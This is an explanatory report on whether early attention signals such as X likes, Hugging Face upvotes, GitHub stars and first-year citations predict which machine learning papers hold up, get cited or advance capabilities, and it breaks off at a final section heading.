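# Do early attention signals predict which machine learning results hold up and matter?

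## What are early attention signals, and what might they predict?

An early attention signal is a count of public interest in a paper during its first days to first year, such as the number of social media shares, upvotes, code bookmarks, press stories or citations. Machine learning researchers usually first post a paper as a preprint, a public version that no reviewer has yet approved, most often on the free server arXiv. People often start reacting within hours, though citations take longer. A conference may accept the paper months after it was posted.

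Readers rely on these counts because nobody can read everything. arXiv receives nearly 30,000 submissions a month across all fields, according to *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026), and hosts more than 558,000 AI papers, according to *GitScholar* (Guandalino, Müller and colleagues, 2026). Whether readers should trust the counts depends on what they want to learn from them and how long they are willing to wait.

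### One paper from posting to conference

In a hypothetical example, four researchers devise a new optimizer, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. They report that it reaches the usual quality with 30 percent less computation than AdamW, the standard choice. They upload their paper to arXiv on the morning of Tuesday 5 May 2026 and submit it the next day to NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences.

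arXiv does not show it at once. Under the schedule in its guide *Availability of submissions*, whatever arrives by 14:00 Eastern time on a Tuesday goes public at 20:00 that evening, unless moderation delays it. A paper that just misses Friday's cutoff waits until Monday evening.

The first attention signals are posts on X, where a paper's authors announce it and a few curators with large followings may then share it. In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) tracked two of these curators, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, from December 2018 to October 2023. The curators posted half of the papers they shared within 24 hours of arXiv release, and 95 percent of their posts came within a week. Anyone with an account can like these posts, expert or not.

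In the same days, the paper may reach Daily Papers, a page run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Any researcher can submit a paper there up to 14 days after its arXiv date, according to Hugging Face's *How we OCR'ed 30,000 papers using Codex, open OCR models and Jobs* (2026), so the window for the optimizer paper closes on 19 May. Users then upvote it. Hugging Face (2024) presents the upvote as a way to recommend a paper and to support its author. These are different motives, and neither requires reading past the abstract. Du and colleagues estimate that the page includes only about 2 to 3 percent of arXiv papers, so appearing there is itself a kind of signal. That signal is not independent of X, because AK helped choose papers for the page in its first year, and a popular post and a place on Daily Papers can both reflect his taste.

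GitHub stars build more slowly. GitHub is where most researchers publish code, and a star is a public bookmark. If the four authors release their code with the paper, the count starts on day one. If they spend a month tidying it, the count stays at zero for that month, however good the optimizer is. Guandalino and colleagues expect stars to reflect practical interest from a specialized audience, whereas reactions on X reflect a broad public. Their dataset links a paper to every repository they found whose front page mentions it, including other people's libraries and reading lists, so the stars may not be for the paper's own code.

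First citations take longer because another team has to read the paper, do its own research and write it up. Guandalino and colleagues estimate this delay at several weeks to months. According to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), preprints have shortened it because researchers can cite a paper before any conference has accepted it.

By then peer review is under way. NeurIPS set 22 July for the release of reviews to authors, eleven weeks after the paper deadline, and 24 September for decisions, with the main sessions in December. ICLR, another leading conference, is somewhat quicker, with a planned deadline of 25 September and decisions on 16 December for its 2027 meeting. It keeps every submission public, including rejected ones. The reviewers are mostly other researchers, working unpaid. ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for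 its 2026 meeting. Unlike the other signals, review requires a few people to judge the paper whether or not it caught their attention.

### Three ways for a paper to succeed

A result holds up if it survives when others reproduce it, replicate it or compare it with rivals under controlled conditions. A paper has later influence if later work uses it, which researchers usually measure by its citations a year or more after it appeared. It is a capability advance if it lets the strongest AI systems do real tasks better or more cheaply.

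A paper can easily do well on one of these and poorly on another. Suppose other teams tune AdamW as carefully as the four authors tuned their own optimizer, and the 30 percent saving shrinks to 2 percent. The claim has not held up, and no large developer trains with the method. The paper may still collect 900 citations in three years, because every new optimizer paper lists it among the rivals and the teams that refuted it have to cite it. Suppose a second paper measures how much memory a certain kind of model layer needs. Everyone who checks gets the same numbers, but only eleven papers cite it. A third paper might describe a change to the way chips pass data to one another that cuts the cost of training the strongest models by a tenth. It gathers only 40 citations, because few people outside the largest companies have a use for it.

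The outcomes are related. A result can advance capabilities only if it holds up, at least in the setting where developers use it. But many results hold up without advancing capabilities. For example, an effect may be real in small models but useless in large ones. Capability advances are also the hardest outcome to observe, because companies disclose only part of how they train their best systems. Citations are the easiest, which is probably why so much research tries to predict them.

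### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means obtaining a paper's reported result again, using either the original code or new code written from the paper. For example, a team that runs the optimizer code and sees the 30 percent saving has reproduced the result. Replication means testing the same claim on new data, such as by training on a different collection of text and looking for the saving there.

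Researchers use "reproducibility" and "replicability" inconsistently, which matters when someone quotes a success rate. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers and found the terms used interchangeably. Building on definitions from the ACM, the main professional society for computing, they reserve "reproducibility" for a different team using the original code and data, and count a rewrite from scratch as "replicability". Rewriting the code is laborious, but it is a stricter test because it exposes anything the original team used but forgot to mention.

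Rerunning a paper's code can reproduce its result without showing that the new method is better. If the released code gives AdamW a bad setting, everyone who runs it will get the same 30 percent. Raff and colleagues describe such cases as "strictly achievable but meaningless". To count as holding up, a result must therefore also survive controlled comparisons, in which outsiders test the new and old methods side by side.

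### Why a reported gain can vanish

A reported gain depends on the baseline, the score it is measured against. Suppose a language model scores 62 out of 100 on a mathematics test when researchers set it up properly, but a team prompts it clumsily and records 50. If the model scores 63 after the team's new training method, the team reports a gain of 13 points when the true gain is 1. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu describe this problem in reinforcement learning, which trains language models by rewarding good answers. They explain that when researchers under-report a model's score before training, almost any training looks effective.

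Unequal tuning produces the same illusion less visibly. A training run has hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose beforehand, and results can depend heavily on them. Researchers naturally spend weeks tuning their own method and may leave the rival on its defaults. Giving both methods identical settings doesn't solve the problem. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best value of one setting, weight decay, is about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends tuning a strong baseline with at least as much care and computing power as the new method, and stating the tuning budget.

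Even with fair tuning, the result can depend on when in training and at what model size the methods are compared. Wen and colleagues warn that two optimizers can swap places late in training, as the learning rate falls, so a comparison that stops halfway may pick the wrong winner. A lead in small models can also shrink in larger ones. Authors also sometimes change several things at once and credit only one of them. Raff and colleagues give the example of metric learning, which teaches models to judge similarity. Papers in that field introduced new layers and optimizers along with the idea they were promoting, and attributed all of the improvement to that idea.

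Luck can also affect a score. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as a model's starting values and the order in which it sees the data, so the same recipe can score differently with a different seed. For example, an old method might score 70, 72 and 74 on three seeds, and a new one 69, 72 and 75. Both average 72, but a team that runs the old method once and keeps the best run of the new one could report 75 against 70. To guard against this, researchers can rerun an unchanged recipe to see how much the score varies, and distrust any difference smaller than that. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares this to measuring one object twice to learn the precision of the ruler. This variation is separate from the uncertainty that arises because a benchmark (a fixed test that yields a score) has a limited number of questions. Even so, published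 margins can be tiny. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) quotes a margin of 0.008 from a paper that doesn't account for seeds, and suggests that some researchers may try seeds until they like the result.

Choosing which benchmarks to report can also make a method look better than it is. A method that is no better than its rival will still beat it on about five of ten benchmarks by chance. Reporting only those five misleads readers, even if every number is correct. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) raises the same problem with the choice of competitors.

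Dishonesty explains little of this. A convincing comparison needs many runs that vary the data, the seed and the hyperparameters. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay et al., 2021) describes the full version as prohibitively expensive, so researchers cut corners. These faults don't show in an abstract or a post on X, and a careful comparison takes weeks or months, so people who like or upvote a paper in its first days are reacting to its claim. If inflated gains attract more of them than honest ones, more early attention could even indicate a less reliable result.

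### Unequal counts

Citations are concentrated in a few papers. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) reports a mean of 6.5 citations and a median of 2 for a Brazilian AI conference with a little over a thousand papers. Three quarters of the papers have 6 or fewer citations, and the top 1 percent hold 27 percent of the total. Without those ten or so papers, the mean would be about 4.8.

Part of the reason is that researchers find papers through the reference lists of other papers, so a paper with many citations is easier to find and cite again. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* offers this cumulative advantage, or Matthew effect, as a partial explanation for the long tail of citations at the leading AI conferences. Papers also differ greatly in how many people they are useful to. Thousands of projects can use one dataset or software library, while a narrow theorem may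 concern a dozen people.

Averages mislead when a few papers get most of the citations. If nine papers have 5 citations each and a tenth has 955, the mean is 100, but no paper has close to 100. A study could correctly report that much-shared papers average 100 citations, yet a reader who expected about 100 for the next one would nearly always be wrong. Attention counts are skewed in the same way. Du and colleagues report that upvotes on Daily Papers have a median of 13, a mean of 23.4 and a maximum of 664. Careful studies therefore compare medians, take logarithms (which turn 10, 100 and 1,000 into evenly spaced steps), or use only the rank order.

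### Measuring a prediction

Spearman correlation takes the last course. It compares two rankings and yields a number from -1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no tendency to agree) to 1 (identical). Suppose five papers rank as follows:

| Paper | Rank by stars in week one | Rank by citations after a year | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 4 |
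| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With no ties, the formula is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences and n is the number of papers. Here S is 10 and n is 5, so the correlation is 1 − 60/120, or 0.5. It would be the same whether Paper B had 400 citations or 40,000. This makes the measure robust to outliers, but less useful to readers who care mainly about them.

Precision at K is the share of the K papers a method picks that are among the true top K. The top two papers are A and B by stars and B and D by citations, so precision at 2 is 50 percent. That is only slightly better than chance, since two papers drawn at random from these five would score 40 percent on average. Guandalino and colleagues set K at 1,000. From a pool of 100,000 papers, random picking would score 1 percent on average, so a precision of 50 percent would be far better than chance.

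Comparing a signal with chance requires the base rate, the share of all comparable results that succeed. If 1,000 papers announce cheaper training and 20 of the methods end up in the strongest models, the base rate is 2 percent. If the most noticed of these papers succeed five times as often as the average, their success rate is 10 percent, so most still fail.

### Why a forecaster would want a signal in week one

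Forecasters of AI progress try to estimate when systems will reach a given ability or cost. Better methods and more computing power both change those dates. If the invented optimizer saved 30 percent, every developer could train a somewhat larger model on the same budget, and forecasters should update their estimates now. Waiting a year for citations would be too slow, and so would waiting for a conference decision, which takes nearly three months at ICLR and more than four at NeurIPS. Weissburg and colleagues complain that research moves faster than conferences, so many papers are out of date by the time their authors present them.

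If a forecaster believed every announcement, ten separate claims of a twofold saving would together imply that training had become a thousand times cheaper. Ignoring every claim until someone has tested it means missing the few that matter. Testing them all is impractical, because a proper comparison of training methods takes substantial money and time, and hundreds of candidates appear each year. A signal from a paper's first week could help a forecaster choose which papers to test. It would not need to be very accurate, as long as five papers chosen using it were more likely to hold up and matter than five drawn at random.

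## Do early citations predict later citations?

On average, early citations predict later ones once a paper has been out for a full year. In *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?*, Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024) counted the yearly citations of the 3,710 papers from 2016 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. The correlation with 2023 citations is 0.40 for citations from 2016, 0.64 for 2017 and 0.76 for 2018. A paper published in November 2016 had only a few weeks to collect citations that year. The table groups the same papers by their citations in 2017.

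| Citations in 2017 | Papers | Median citations in 2020 | Mean citations in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 953 | 0 | 1.0 |
| At least 1 | 2,757 | 3 | 13.0 |
| At least 3 | 1,550 | 6 | 21.6 |
| At least 10 | 481 | 23 | 57.0 |
| At least 20 | 190 | 54 | 114.9 |

The 190 papers in the last row are about 5 percent of the 3,710 papers, but they received roughly 60 percent of the whole set's citations in 2020. Of the 953 papers with no citations in 2017, fewer than ten received ten or more in 2020, so a reader who skipped them would have missed little within four years. Predicting the 2020 count for a single paper is much harder, because the standard deviation in the last row is 236, twice the mean.

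First-year citations also predict less well over the long term. Stegehuis, Litvak and Waltman (2015), in *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications*, quote Jian Wang's analysis of every 1980 publication in the Web of Science, a large citation database. The Spearman correlation between a paper's citations so far and its total after 31 years was 0.266 in year one and 0.756 in year three. Part of that rise occurs because the final total includes the early citations.

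### Why citation counts persist

Cumulative advantage, where citations attract more citations, helps preserve an early lead, and so do lasting differences in how useful papers are. A citation count alone can't separate the two. Age reduces the lead, because people start citing newer papers that incorporate the result.

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, combined the three mechanisms in one formula. A paper's total citations at time t after publication are

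c(t) = m(exp(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

- m is the average number of references in a new paper. It is the same for every paper, and the authors set it to 30 because their results did not depend on the choice.
- λ, the relative fitness, is the strength of the research community's response to this paper compared with others. It covers novelty, importance and anything else that makes people cite a paper. The authors estimate it from the citation record, without judging the content.
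- μ, the immediacy, sets how soon citations peak.
- σ, the longevity, sets how slowly interest fades.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. It reaches one half when t equals exp(μ), so exp(μ) serves as the paper's characteristic time.

Differentiating the formula shows that a paper gains citations at the rate λP(t)(c + m), where P(t) is a curve of current interest that rises after publication and then decays slowly. The rate increases with c, the number of citations the paper already has. The constant m acts like 30 extra citations that every paper starts with, so a paper with none can still get its first. Cumulative advantage therefore hardly matters for papers that receive only a few citations. The estimated threshold is a final total of about 8.5 citations, more than most papers at the Brazilian conference described earlier have received.

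As t grows, Φ approaches 1 and total citations approach m(exp(λ) − 1). The final count therefore depends only on λ, not on how quickly the citations accumulate.

### What one early count leaves open

Suppose that two papers each have 30 citations after one year. Let m = 30 and σ = 1, and measure t in years.

The fast paper has μ = 0, so its characteristic time is one year. At t = 1, Φ(0) is 0.5, so 30 = 30(exp(0.5λ) − 1). This gives exp(0.5λ) = 2, so λ is about 1.39 and exp(λ) is 4. The final total is 30 × (4 − 1), or 90 citations.

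The slow paper has μ = ln 2, a characteristic time of two years. At t = 1, Φ(−0.69) is about 0.244, so reaching 30 citations requires a much higher fitness, λ = 0.693/0.244, or about 2.84. The paper's final total is about 480 citations.

| Years after publication | Fast paper | Slow paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 56 | 94 |
| 3 | 69 | 164 |
| 5 | 81 | 278 |
| 10 | 88 | 411 |
| Eventually | 90 | about 480 |

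A single citation count isn't enough to determine three unknowns. A paper with 30 citations may already be attracting fewer each year, or it may have only begun to be cited. In this example, a second count a year later distinguishes the two cases, but real citations arrive irregularly, so telling them apart with confidence would take more data.

Wang, Song and Barabási found a similar pattern in real papers. Papers with equal citation counts two years after publication later diverged in their totals. Among papers with λ near 1 from three journals of very different prestige, the totals differed at first but had converged by year 20.

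Whether the formula can forecast citations is more contested. *Quantifying long-term scientific impact* fitted it to the first five years of citations to physics papers from the 1960s and gave a range of likely totals for each paper. Thirty years after publication, only 6.5 percent of the papers lay outside their range, but this is a weak test of precision because wider ranges are easier to hit. Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, repeated the analysis and found that 14.75 percent of papers got absurd values, with μ above 5 and λ above 10. A λ of 10 implies a final total of about 660,000 citations. They concluded that the short-term count itself was a better forecast. *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) attributed these values to overfitting, which standard methods can prevent, and maintained that the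 model beat the simple forecast even without those methods.

Later work partly supports both sides. In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) sorted 4,669 physics papers from 1960 to 1968, each with at least ten citations in its first five years, into four classes by the shape of their citation histories over 50 years. They then fitted the formula to each paper's first ten years. For the class that faded fastest, 36 percent of the papers, the best forecast was no further citations. The formula did better for the other classes, but for the slowest class it was still wrong by about 40 percent on average.

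A forecaster would most want to find the papers in that slowest class. There were only 374 of them, 8 percent of the sample, but about 60 percent were among the most cited tenth after 50 years, so they made up roughly half of that tenth. Two years after publication, their citation counts looked like everyone else's. The sample excluded papers with few early citations, so the result shows only that, among papers that had already done well, early counts did not predict which would be cited most.

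*Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (Raff, 2022) fits a different statistical model to papers from psychology, economics, social science and medicine, and finds a similar delay. Most of the citation patterns in the model start to change a paper's yearly citation rate only about two years after publication.

### Forecasting a range from the first year

Stegehuis and colleagues responded to this uncertainty by predicting a range of outcomes for each paper. They used 56,207 physics papers from 1984 and two predictors: citations received by the end of 1985, and the journal's impact factor, the average number of citations to its recent papers. The outcome was the number of citations from 1986 to 2013. For each chosen point in the distribution, such as the median or the 95th percentile, they fitted

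q = C × IF^β × (c₁ + 0.5)^γ

where IF is the impact factor and c₁ the early count. The added 0.5 prevents a forecast of zero for every paper without early citations. Each point in the distribution gets its own C, β and γ, so two papers with the same early count and journal get the same range, and the range can be wide.

Using both predictors worked better than using either alone. In large groups of similar papers, the predicted medians and 80th percentiles matched the actual values very well, but the predicted 95th percentiles were less accurate. The exponents β and γ also shrink toward the top of the distribution. A first-year citation count is therefore a good guide to whether a paper will be ordinary or above average, but a weaker guide to how many citations the most-cited papers will receive.

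Stegehuis and colleagues also tested whether a model built on old papers works on new ones, as forecasters always have to assume. They fitted their model to papers from 1990, followed for ten years, and applied it to papers from 2000. Half of the new papers should have fallen below their predicted median, but only 43 percent did, because reference lists had grown longer and papers were receiving more citations. Dividing every count by the average for its year fixed the problem. The corrected model predicts how a paper will compare with the average for its year, such as twice that average, instead of a citation count. Machine learning is growing fast, so a fixed rule such as "20 citations in the first year" will also become outdated, and comparing a paper with others of the same age is safer.

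### Late recognition and novel work

Some papers, known as Sleeping Beauties, go almost unnoticed for years before their citations surge. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) measured how common they are among 22.4 million papers from the natural and social sciences. They drew a straight line from each paper's citation count in its publication year to its count in its peak year. For every year up to the peak, they subtracted the actual count from the line's value and divided the result by the actual count, or by 1 if that count was zero. The sum of these results is the paper's "beauty coefficient". Steady growth scores 0. A paper with no citations in its first seven calendar years and 11 in the eighth, its peak, scores 33.

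About 1 percent of papers score 33 or more, so mild cases are uncommon but not extremely rare. The top 1,000, about one paper in 22,000, score at least 318. Ke and colleagues found no natural gap between Sleeping Beauties and ordinary papers. Citations took off in 2002 for Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points, an origin of the data-compression method called principal component analysis, and in 1994 for Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum mechanics.

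Readers from other fields seem to explain many of these revivals. For about 80 percent of the top 1,000, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Extrapolating from a paper's first years can't predict that researchers in another field will discover it, and Wang, Song and Barabási list such cases among the limits of their formula. One of their examples is Erdős and Rényi's work on random graphs, whose citations rose sharply four decades later, when network science emerged.

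Citations also tend to come late for unusual research in general. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, studied 1,056,936 articles from 2001 across all disciplines. They scored each article on the pairs of journals in its reference list that no earlier article had cited together, giving more weight to pairs from distant fields. 11 percent of articles had any such pair. They called an article highly novel if its score was in the top 1 percent of its field, and a big hit if its citations were in the top 1 percent for its field and year.

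Over 14 years, highly novel articles had 40 percent higher odds of becoming big hits than comparable articles with no new pairs. They were less likely to be among the most cited in the first three years, and pulled ahead only from the fourth. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to pull ahead. A forecaster who ranks papers by early citations would therefore tend to miss the kind of work most likely to produce a breakthrough. But a 40 percent increase raises a chance of about 1 in 100 to only about 1.4 in 100, so novelty alone is a poor reason to expect a hit. This measure of novelty may also work poorly for machine learning, where researchers mostly cite conference papers and preprints.

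### Citation histories in computing

Successful AI papers now gather citations faster than they used to. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. Among papers that reached 25 citations, the average time to do so fell from about 1,150 days to about 700. Slow papers from recent years may not have reached 25 yet, which would by itself shorten the average, but the steepest fall came between 2010 and 2019, and most papers from those years had had enough time to reach 25. The paper attributes the change to preprints and shared code. Because the average is still nearly two years, many successful papers have modest citation counts after one year.

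*Fifty Years of ISCA* (2023) tracks citations to the most cited papers at the leading conference on computer architecture. Top papers from after 2005, including Google's 2017 paper on its TPU chip for machine learning, often had very large bursts of citations almost immediately. Several older papers had an early burst, a lull, and then heavy citation again. One of these was SPLASH-2, the conference's most cited paper ever, so a forecast extrapolated from its lull would have been far too low.

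Test-of-time awards, which conferences give to papers that have had lasting influence, often ten or more years after publication, offer a check that does not rest on citations alone. *CausalCite* (2023) compared 72 winners from ten leading AI conferences with 720 other papers, ten drawn at random from the same conference and year as each winner. Winning correlated at 0.491 with total citations, which is fairly strong for a yes-or-no outcome when only one paper in eleven won.

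The link is weaker for the very top papers. *Go Wide, Go Deep* (2019) compared 40 award-winning computer science papers with the most cited papers from the same year and venue, and found that the winners did not always have the most citations ten years after publication. *Crystal* (2026) ranked papers from 1996 by the number of citations that reflect a high impact on the citing work. A paper by Carletta came fourth, with 190 such citations, but still won the award of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

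Awards are also not fully independent of citations, because some conferences automatically nominate their five most cited papers from a given year, as *Go Wide, Go Deep* reports. These three comparisons use citation totals built up over many years, so they support citations as a rough measure of lasting influence but don't show how often the winners were cited in their first year.

### Shorter citation lives in AI

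AI researchers increasingly cite recent work. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, examined about 300,000 arXiv papers from 15 fields and found that the average age of a paper's references in AI fields fell from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022. In language processing, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, found that about 62 percent of cited papers were from the previous five years and 17 percent were more than ten years old. The newest subfields cite even more recent work. In research on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, 62.2 percent of citations go to papers less than two years old, according to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025).

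When a field doubles its output, a larger share of the available papers is recent, so reference lists get younger even if each paper attracts citations for as long as before. Following individual works over time tests more directly whether their lives are getting shorter. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) followed 62 language models across 108,514 papers that cite them, and counted only papers that used the model as part of their method. Use peaked about 4 years after release for models from 2019, after 2 years for those from 2022, and after 1.5 years for those from 2023. With each later release year, the time to the peak shrank by 27 percent, and the time that use stayed at or above half its peak shrank by 23 percent.

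The analysis leaves out models whose use was still rising, which could exaggerate the trend, but the estimate held up when Trišović varied the minimum age for inclusion. Language models may also age faster than research such as datasets or theorems, because newer models directly replace older ones.

In the formula of Wang, Song and Barabási, papers that age faster have a smaller μ, and their early citation counts are more informative. A paper with 30 citations after one year and a characteristic time of six months will end up with only about 45, so two thirds of its citations have already arrived. With the same early count, the final total would be 90 if the characteristic time were one year and more than 450 if it were two years. A forecaster who is unsure how fast a paper will age therefore makes a smaller error in a field where papers age quickly.

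Data from Church and colleagues loosely fit this reasoning. Citations in a paper's first full year correlated with citations six years later at 0.64 for language-processing papers, against 0.54 for about a million papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The results for physics papers from the 1960s and 1980s therefore probably understate how well first-year citations predict later ones in AI today.

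However, fast turnover hurts papers that gain citations slowly. If highly novel papers still need four years to overtake others in citations, as they did across the sciences, much of a fast-moving subfield will have stopped reading papers that old by then. Other researchers may rediscover the idea and receive the citations. We don't know how often this happens in machine learning.

Even in a fast field, citations become the main predictor only as they accumulate. Guandalino and colleagues find that GitHub activity and author reputation provide much of the signal before then.

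## Do social media posts and GitHub stars predict later citations?

Likes on X poorly predict how many citations a paper will have a year later. GitHub stars predict citations better, and they are most useful in the first two weeks, when few people have had time to cite the paper. But the link is too weak to reliably predict any one paper's citations, and people can buy stars.

### Tweets about preprints

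Shuai, Pepe and Bollen (2012), in *How the Scientific Community Reacts to Newly Submitted Preprints*, followed 4,606 papers posted to arXiv between October 2010 and May 2011, mostly in physics and mathematics. They searched a random tenth of all tweets for links to these papers and took download counts from arXiv's logs. Twitter mentions peaked within five days of submission for more than 70 percent of the papers, and for more than 80 percent, all the tweets came on a single day. Downloads of most papers continued for over 100 days.

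Shuai and colleagues had to look up citations by hand, so they did this only for the 70 papers with the most tweets, seven months to a year after submission. Those papers had 431 citations in total, 62 of them to a single paper. Tweets and citations correlated at 0.45. In a model that adjusted for each paper's age, each sampled tweet was associated with about 0.15 more citations. Since the sample included one tweet in ten, that is roughly one extra citation for every 67 tweets.

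The correlation fell to 0.26 when Shuai and colleagues dropped the two most tweeted papers, so two of the 70 papers accounted for much of it. The sample also included only heavily tweeted papers, so the result can't show whether they do better than the thousands that few people tweeted about.

Larger studies, mostly outside computing, found weaker correlations. *Alternative metrics in scientometrics* (Bornmann, 2014) pooled earlier research and found a correlation of 0.003 between tweets and citations. The review *Scholarly use of social media and altmetrics* (2016) reports correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 in large-scale studies, with higher values in samples from a single journal or discipline. The correlations are low partly because most papers get no tweets. In *Tweeting biomedicine* (2013), fewer than 10 percent of 1.4 million biomedical papers from 2010 to 2012 had at least one.

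*Tweeting biomedicine* also describes how differences in papers' ages can distort this kind of comparison. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, while newer ones appeared when more researchers were on Twitter. If a study mixes the two, the most tweeted papers will tend to have the fewest citations, which can hide a real link or even make it look negative. *Tweeting biomedicine* therefore calculated its correlation only on papers from 2011.

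Some online counts correlate more strongly with citations. Bornmann's pooled correlation was 0.12 for blog posts and 0.51 for Mendeley, a program in which researchers store papers they may want to read or cite. *Early Indicators of Scientific Impact* (Akella, Alhoori and colleagues, 2020) used 21 features, mostly online counts, of 12,374 articles from 2015 to predict citations more than a year later. The number of Mendeley readers mattered most, ahead of anything from Twitter. This makes sense, because saving a paper to a reference library is a step towards citing it, whereas a tweet takes a few seconds and doesn't imply any plan to use the paper. A GitHub star probably falls somewhere in between, since it takes as little effort as a tweet but usually comes from someone who writes code.

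### The GitScholar test

Guandalino and colleagues tested stars on a much larger scale. They searched for every GitHub repository whose README, the text on a project's front page, contains the word "arxiv", and found about 444,000. For each one they recorded the dates of its stars, forks (copies that other people make to modify), issues (reported problems) and pull requests (proposed changes). They used the README's edit history to find when a link to a paper appeared or disappeared. They linked these records to about 558,000 AI papers, the papers' citations and more than 820,000 authors.

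The dataset is useful because its records are dated, which let Guandalino and colleagues give their models only the information available on a given day. Using today's star count to predict last year's citations would not be a fair test, because many of the stars came after the citations.

Guandalino and colleagues trained models to forecast how many citations a paper would have exactly one year after publication, updating the forecast every week during that year. They trained the models on 101,428 papers published between March 2021 and March 2023, and used 18,115 papers from the next three months to decide when to stop training. They then tested the models on 94,525 papers published between 18 June 2024 and 17 June 2025. They left a year before the test period so that the one-year citation counts needed for training already existed when the first test paper came out.

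They trained a small neural network on each of four sets of information:

| Model | What it knows on the day of the forecast |
|---|---|
| Citations only | The paper's age and its citations so far |
| Citations and authors | The same, plus how many papers each author has published and how often people have cited related papers |
| Citations and GitHub | The first row, plus the stars, forks, issues and pull requests of every repository that links to the paper, and the stars and forks gained since the link appeared |
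| All three | Everything above |

Each model ranked the test papers by forecast citations and was scored on its precision at 1,000. A random list would have got about 11 of the 1,000 right.

GitHub data helped most one to two weeks after publication, when the model with citation, author and GitHub data had a precision up to 12 percentage points higher than the model with only citation and author data. That meant finding about 120 more of the 1,000 papers. The advantage then shrank as citations accumulated. The model with GitHub data but no author data also beat the one with author data but no GitHub data throughout, although many readers go by an author's record when they have nothing else. When Guandalino and colleagues replaced the neural network with LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, the curves looked much the same, so the result doesn't depend on one kind of model.

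A star count alone is unlikely to give the same gain, because the model also used forks, issues, pull requests, each repository's growth rate, and the citations of other papers that the same repositories link to.

A missing GitHub link is a good reason to expect few citations, but having one is a very weak reason to expect many. About 77 percent of the AI papers had a link from at least one repository within a year, and for the most cited 1 percent the share was close to 100 percent. Discarding every paper without a link would remove 23 percent of the papers and almost none of the future top 1,000, but it would raise a random pick's chance of being in that group only from about 1.1 to 1.4 percent. Guandalino and colleagues measured links over the whole first year, so their results don't show how much a missing link means in the first week. The signal also works badly outside computing, since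 almost half of the high-impact physics papers had no link.

### Likes compared with stars

Guandalino and colleagues also compared stars with likes on Twitter (now X). X does not provide its data for free, so they used the latest suitable public collection, which has tweets from 2010 to 2019 containing the word "arXiv". They removed the 30 most active automated accounts, added up the likes on the remaining tweets about each paper, and compared the totals with citations a year later. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

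| Count | Papers | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter likes, up to 2019 | About 52,000 papers with at least one tweet | -0.103 |
| Twitter likes, up to 2019 | Only those with at least one like | 0.035 |
| GitHub stars, November 2019 | About 33,000 papers with a link from a repository | 0.259 |
| GitHub stars, November 2019 | Only those with at least one star | 0.272 |
| GitHub stars, June 2025 | About 95,000 AI papers from 2024 and 2025 | 0.374 |

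The figure is negative because many papers with no likes went on to receive a lot of citations, not because likes put people off citing a paper. Most tweets about papers get no likes. Of the 3.1 million tweets about arXiv papers that Shimada, Kazama and colleagues (2021) collected from 2007 to January 2020, only 25.8 percent had at least one. When Guandalino and colleagues excluded the papers without likes, they found a tiny positive correlation. The same filter hardly changed the result for stars, so even a count of zero stars carries some information.

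But the comparison may be unfair to Twitter. Shimada and colleagues found tweets about roughly 982,000 papers, while Guandalino and colleagues used a collection of about 330,000 tweets on 125,000 papers. That collection may have missed people who shared a shortened link without writing "arXiv", and their tweets may not have been typical. A correlation of 0.035 from a partial record still gives little support for likes as a predictor, but it is an imprecise estimate.

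### What 0.374 means for a single paper

A rank correlation of 0.374 between stars and citations would mean roughly that a paper with more stars than another also has more citations 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. This estimate assumes that the link is equally strong at every level, which is only roughly true of real counts because many are zero. The conversion treats both rankings as bell-shaped scales with a correlation of r = 2 sin(π × 0.374/6), or about 0.39. The chance that two randomly chosen papers come in the same order on both scales is then 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, or about 63 percent.

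On the same assumption, a paper in the top tenth by stars has about a 26 percent chance of being in the top tenth by citations, compared with 10 percent for a paper picked at random. But it also has about a 23 percent chance of being in the bottom half by citations.

Stars are useful to someone who has 1,000 papers and time to read 100. The 100 papers with the most stars would include about 26 of the 100 most cited, compared with about 10 in a random selection. Stars are not much use for judging whether a particular paper will matter. Guandalino and colleagues likewise see such methods as a way to rank large numbers of papers roughly, not to assess any one of them accurately.

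### What the star totals measure

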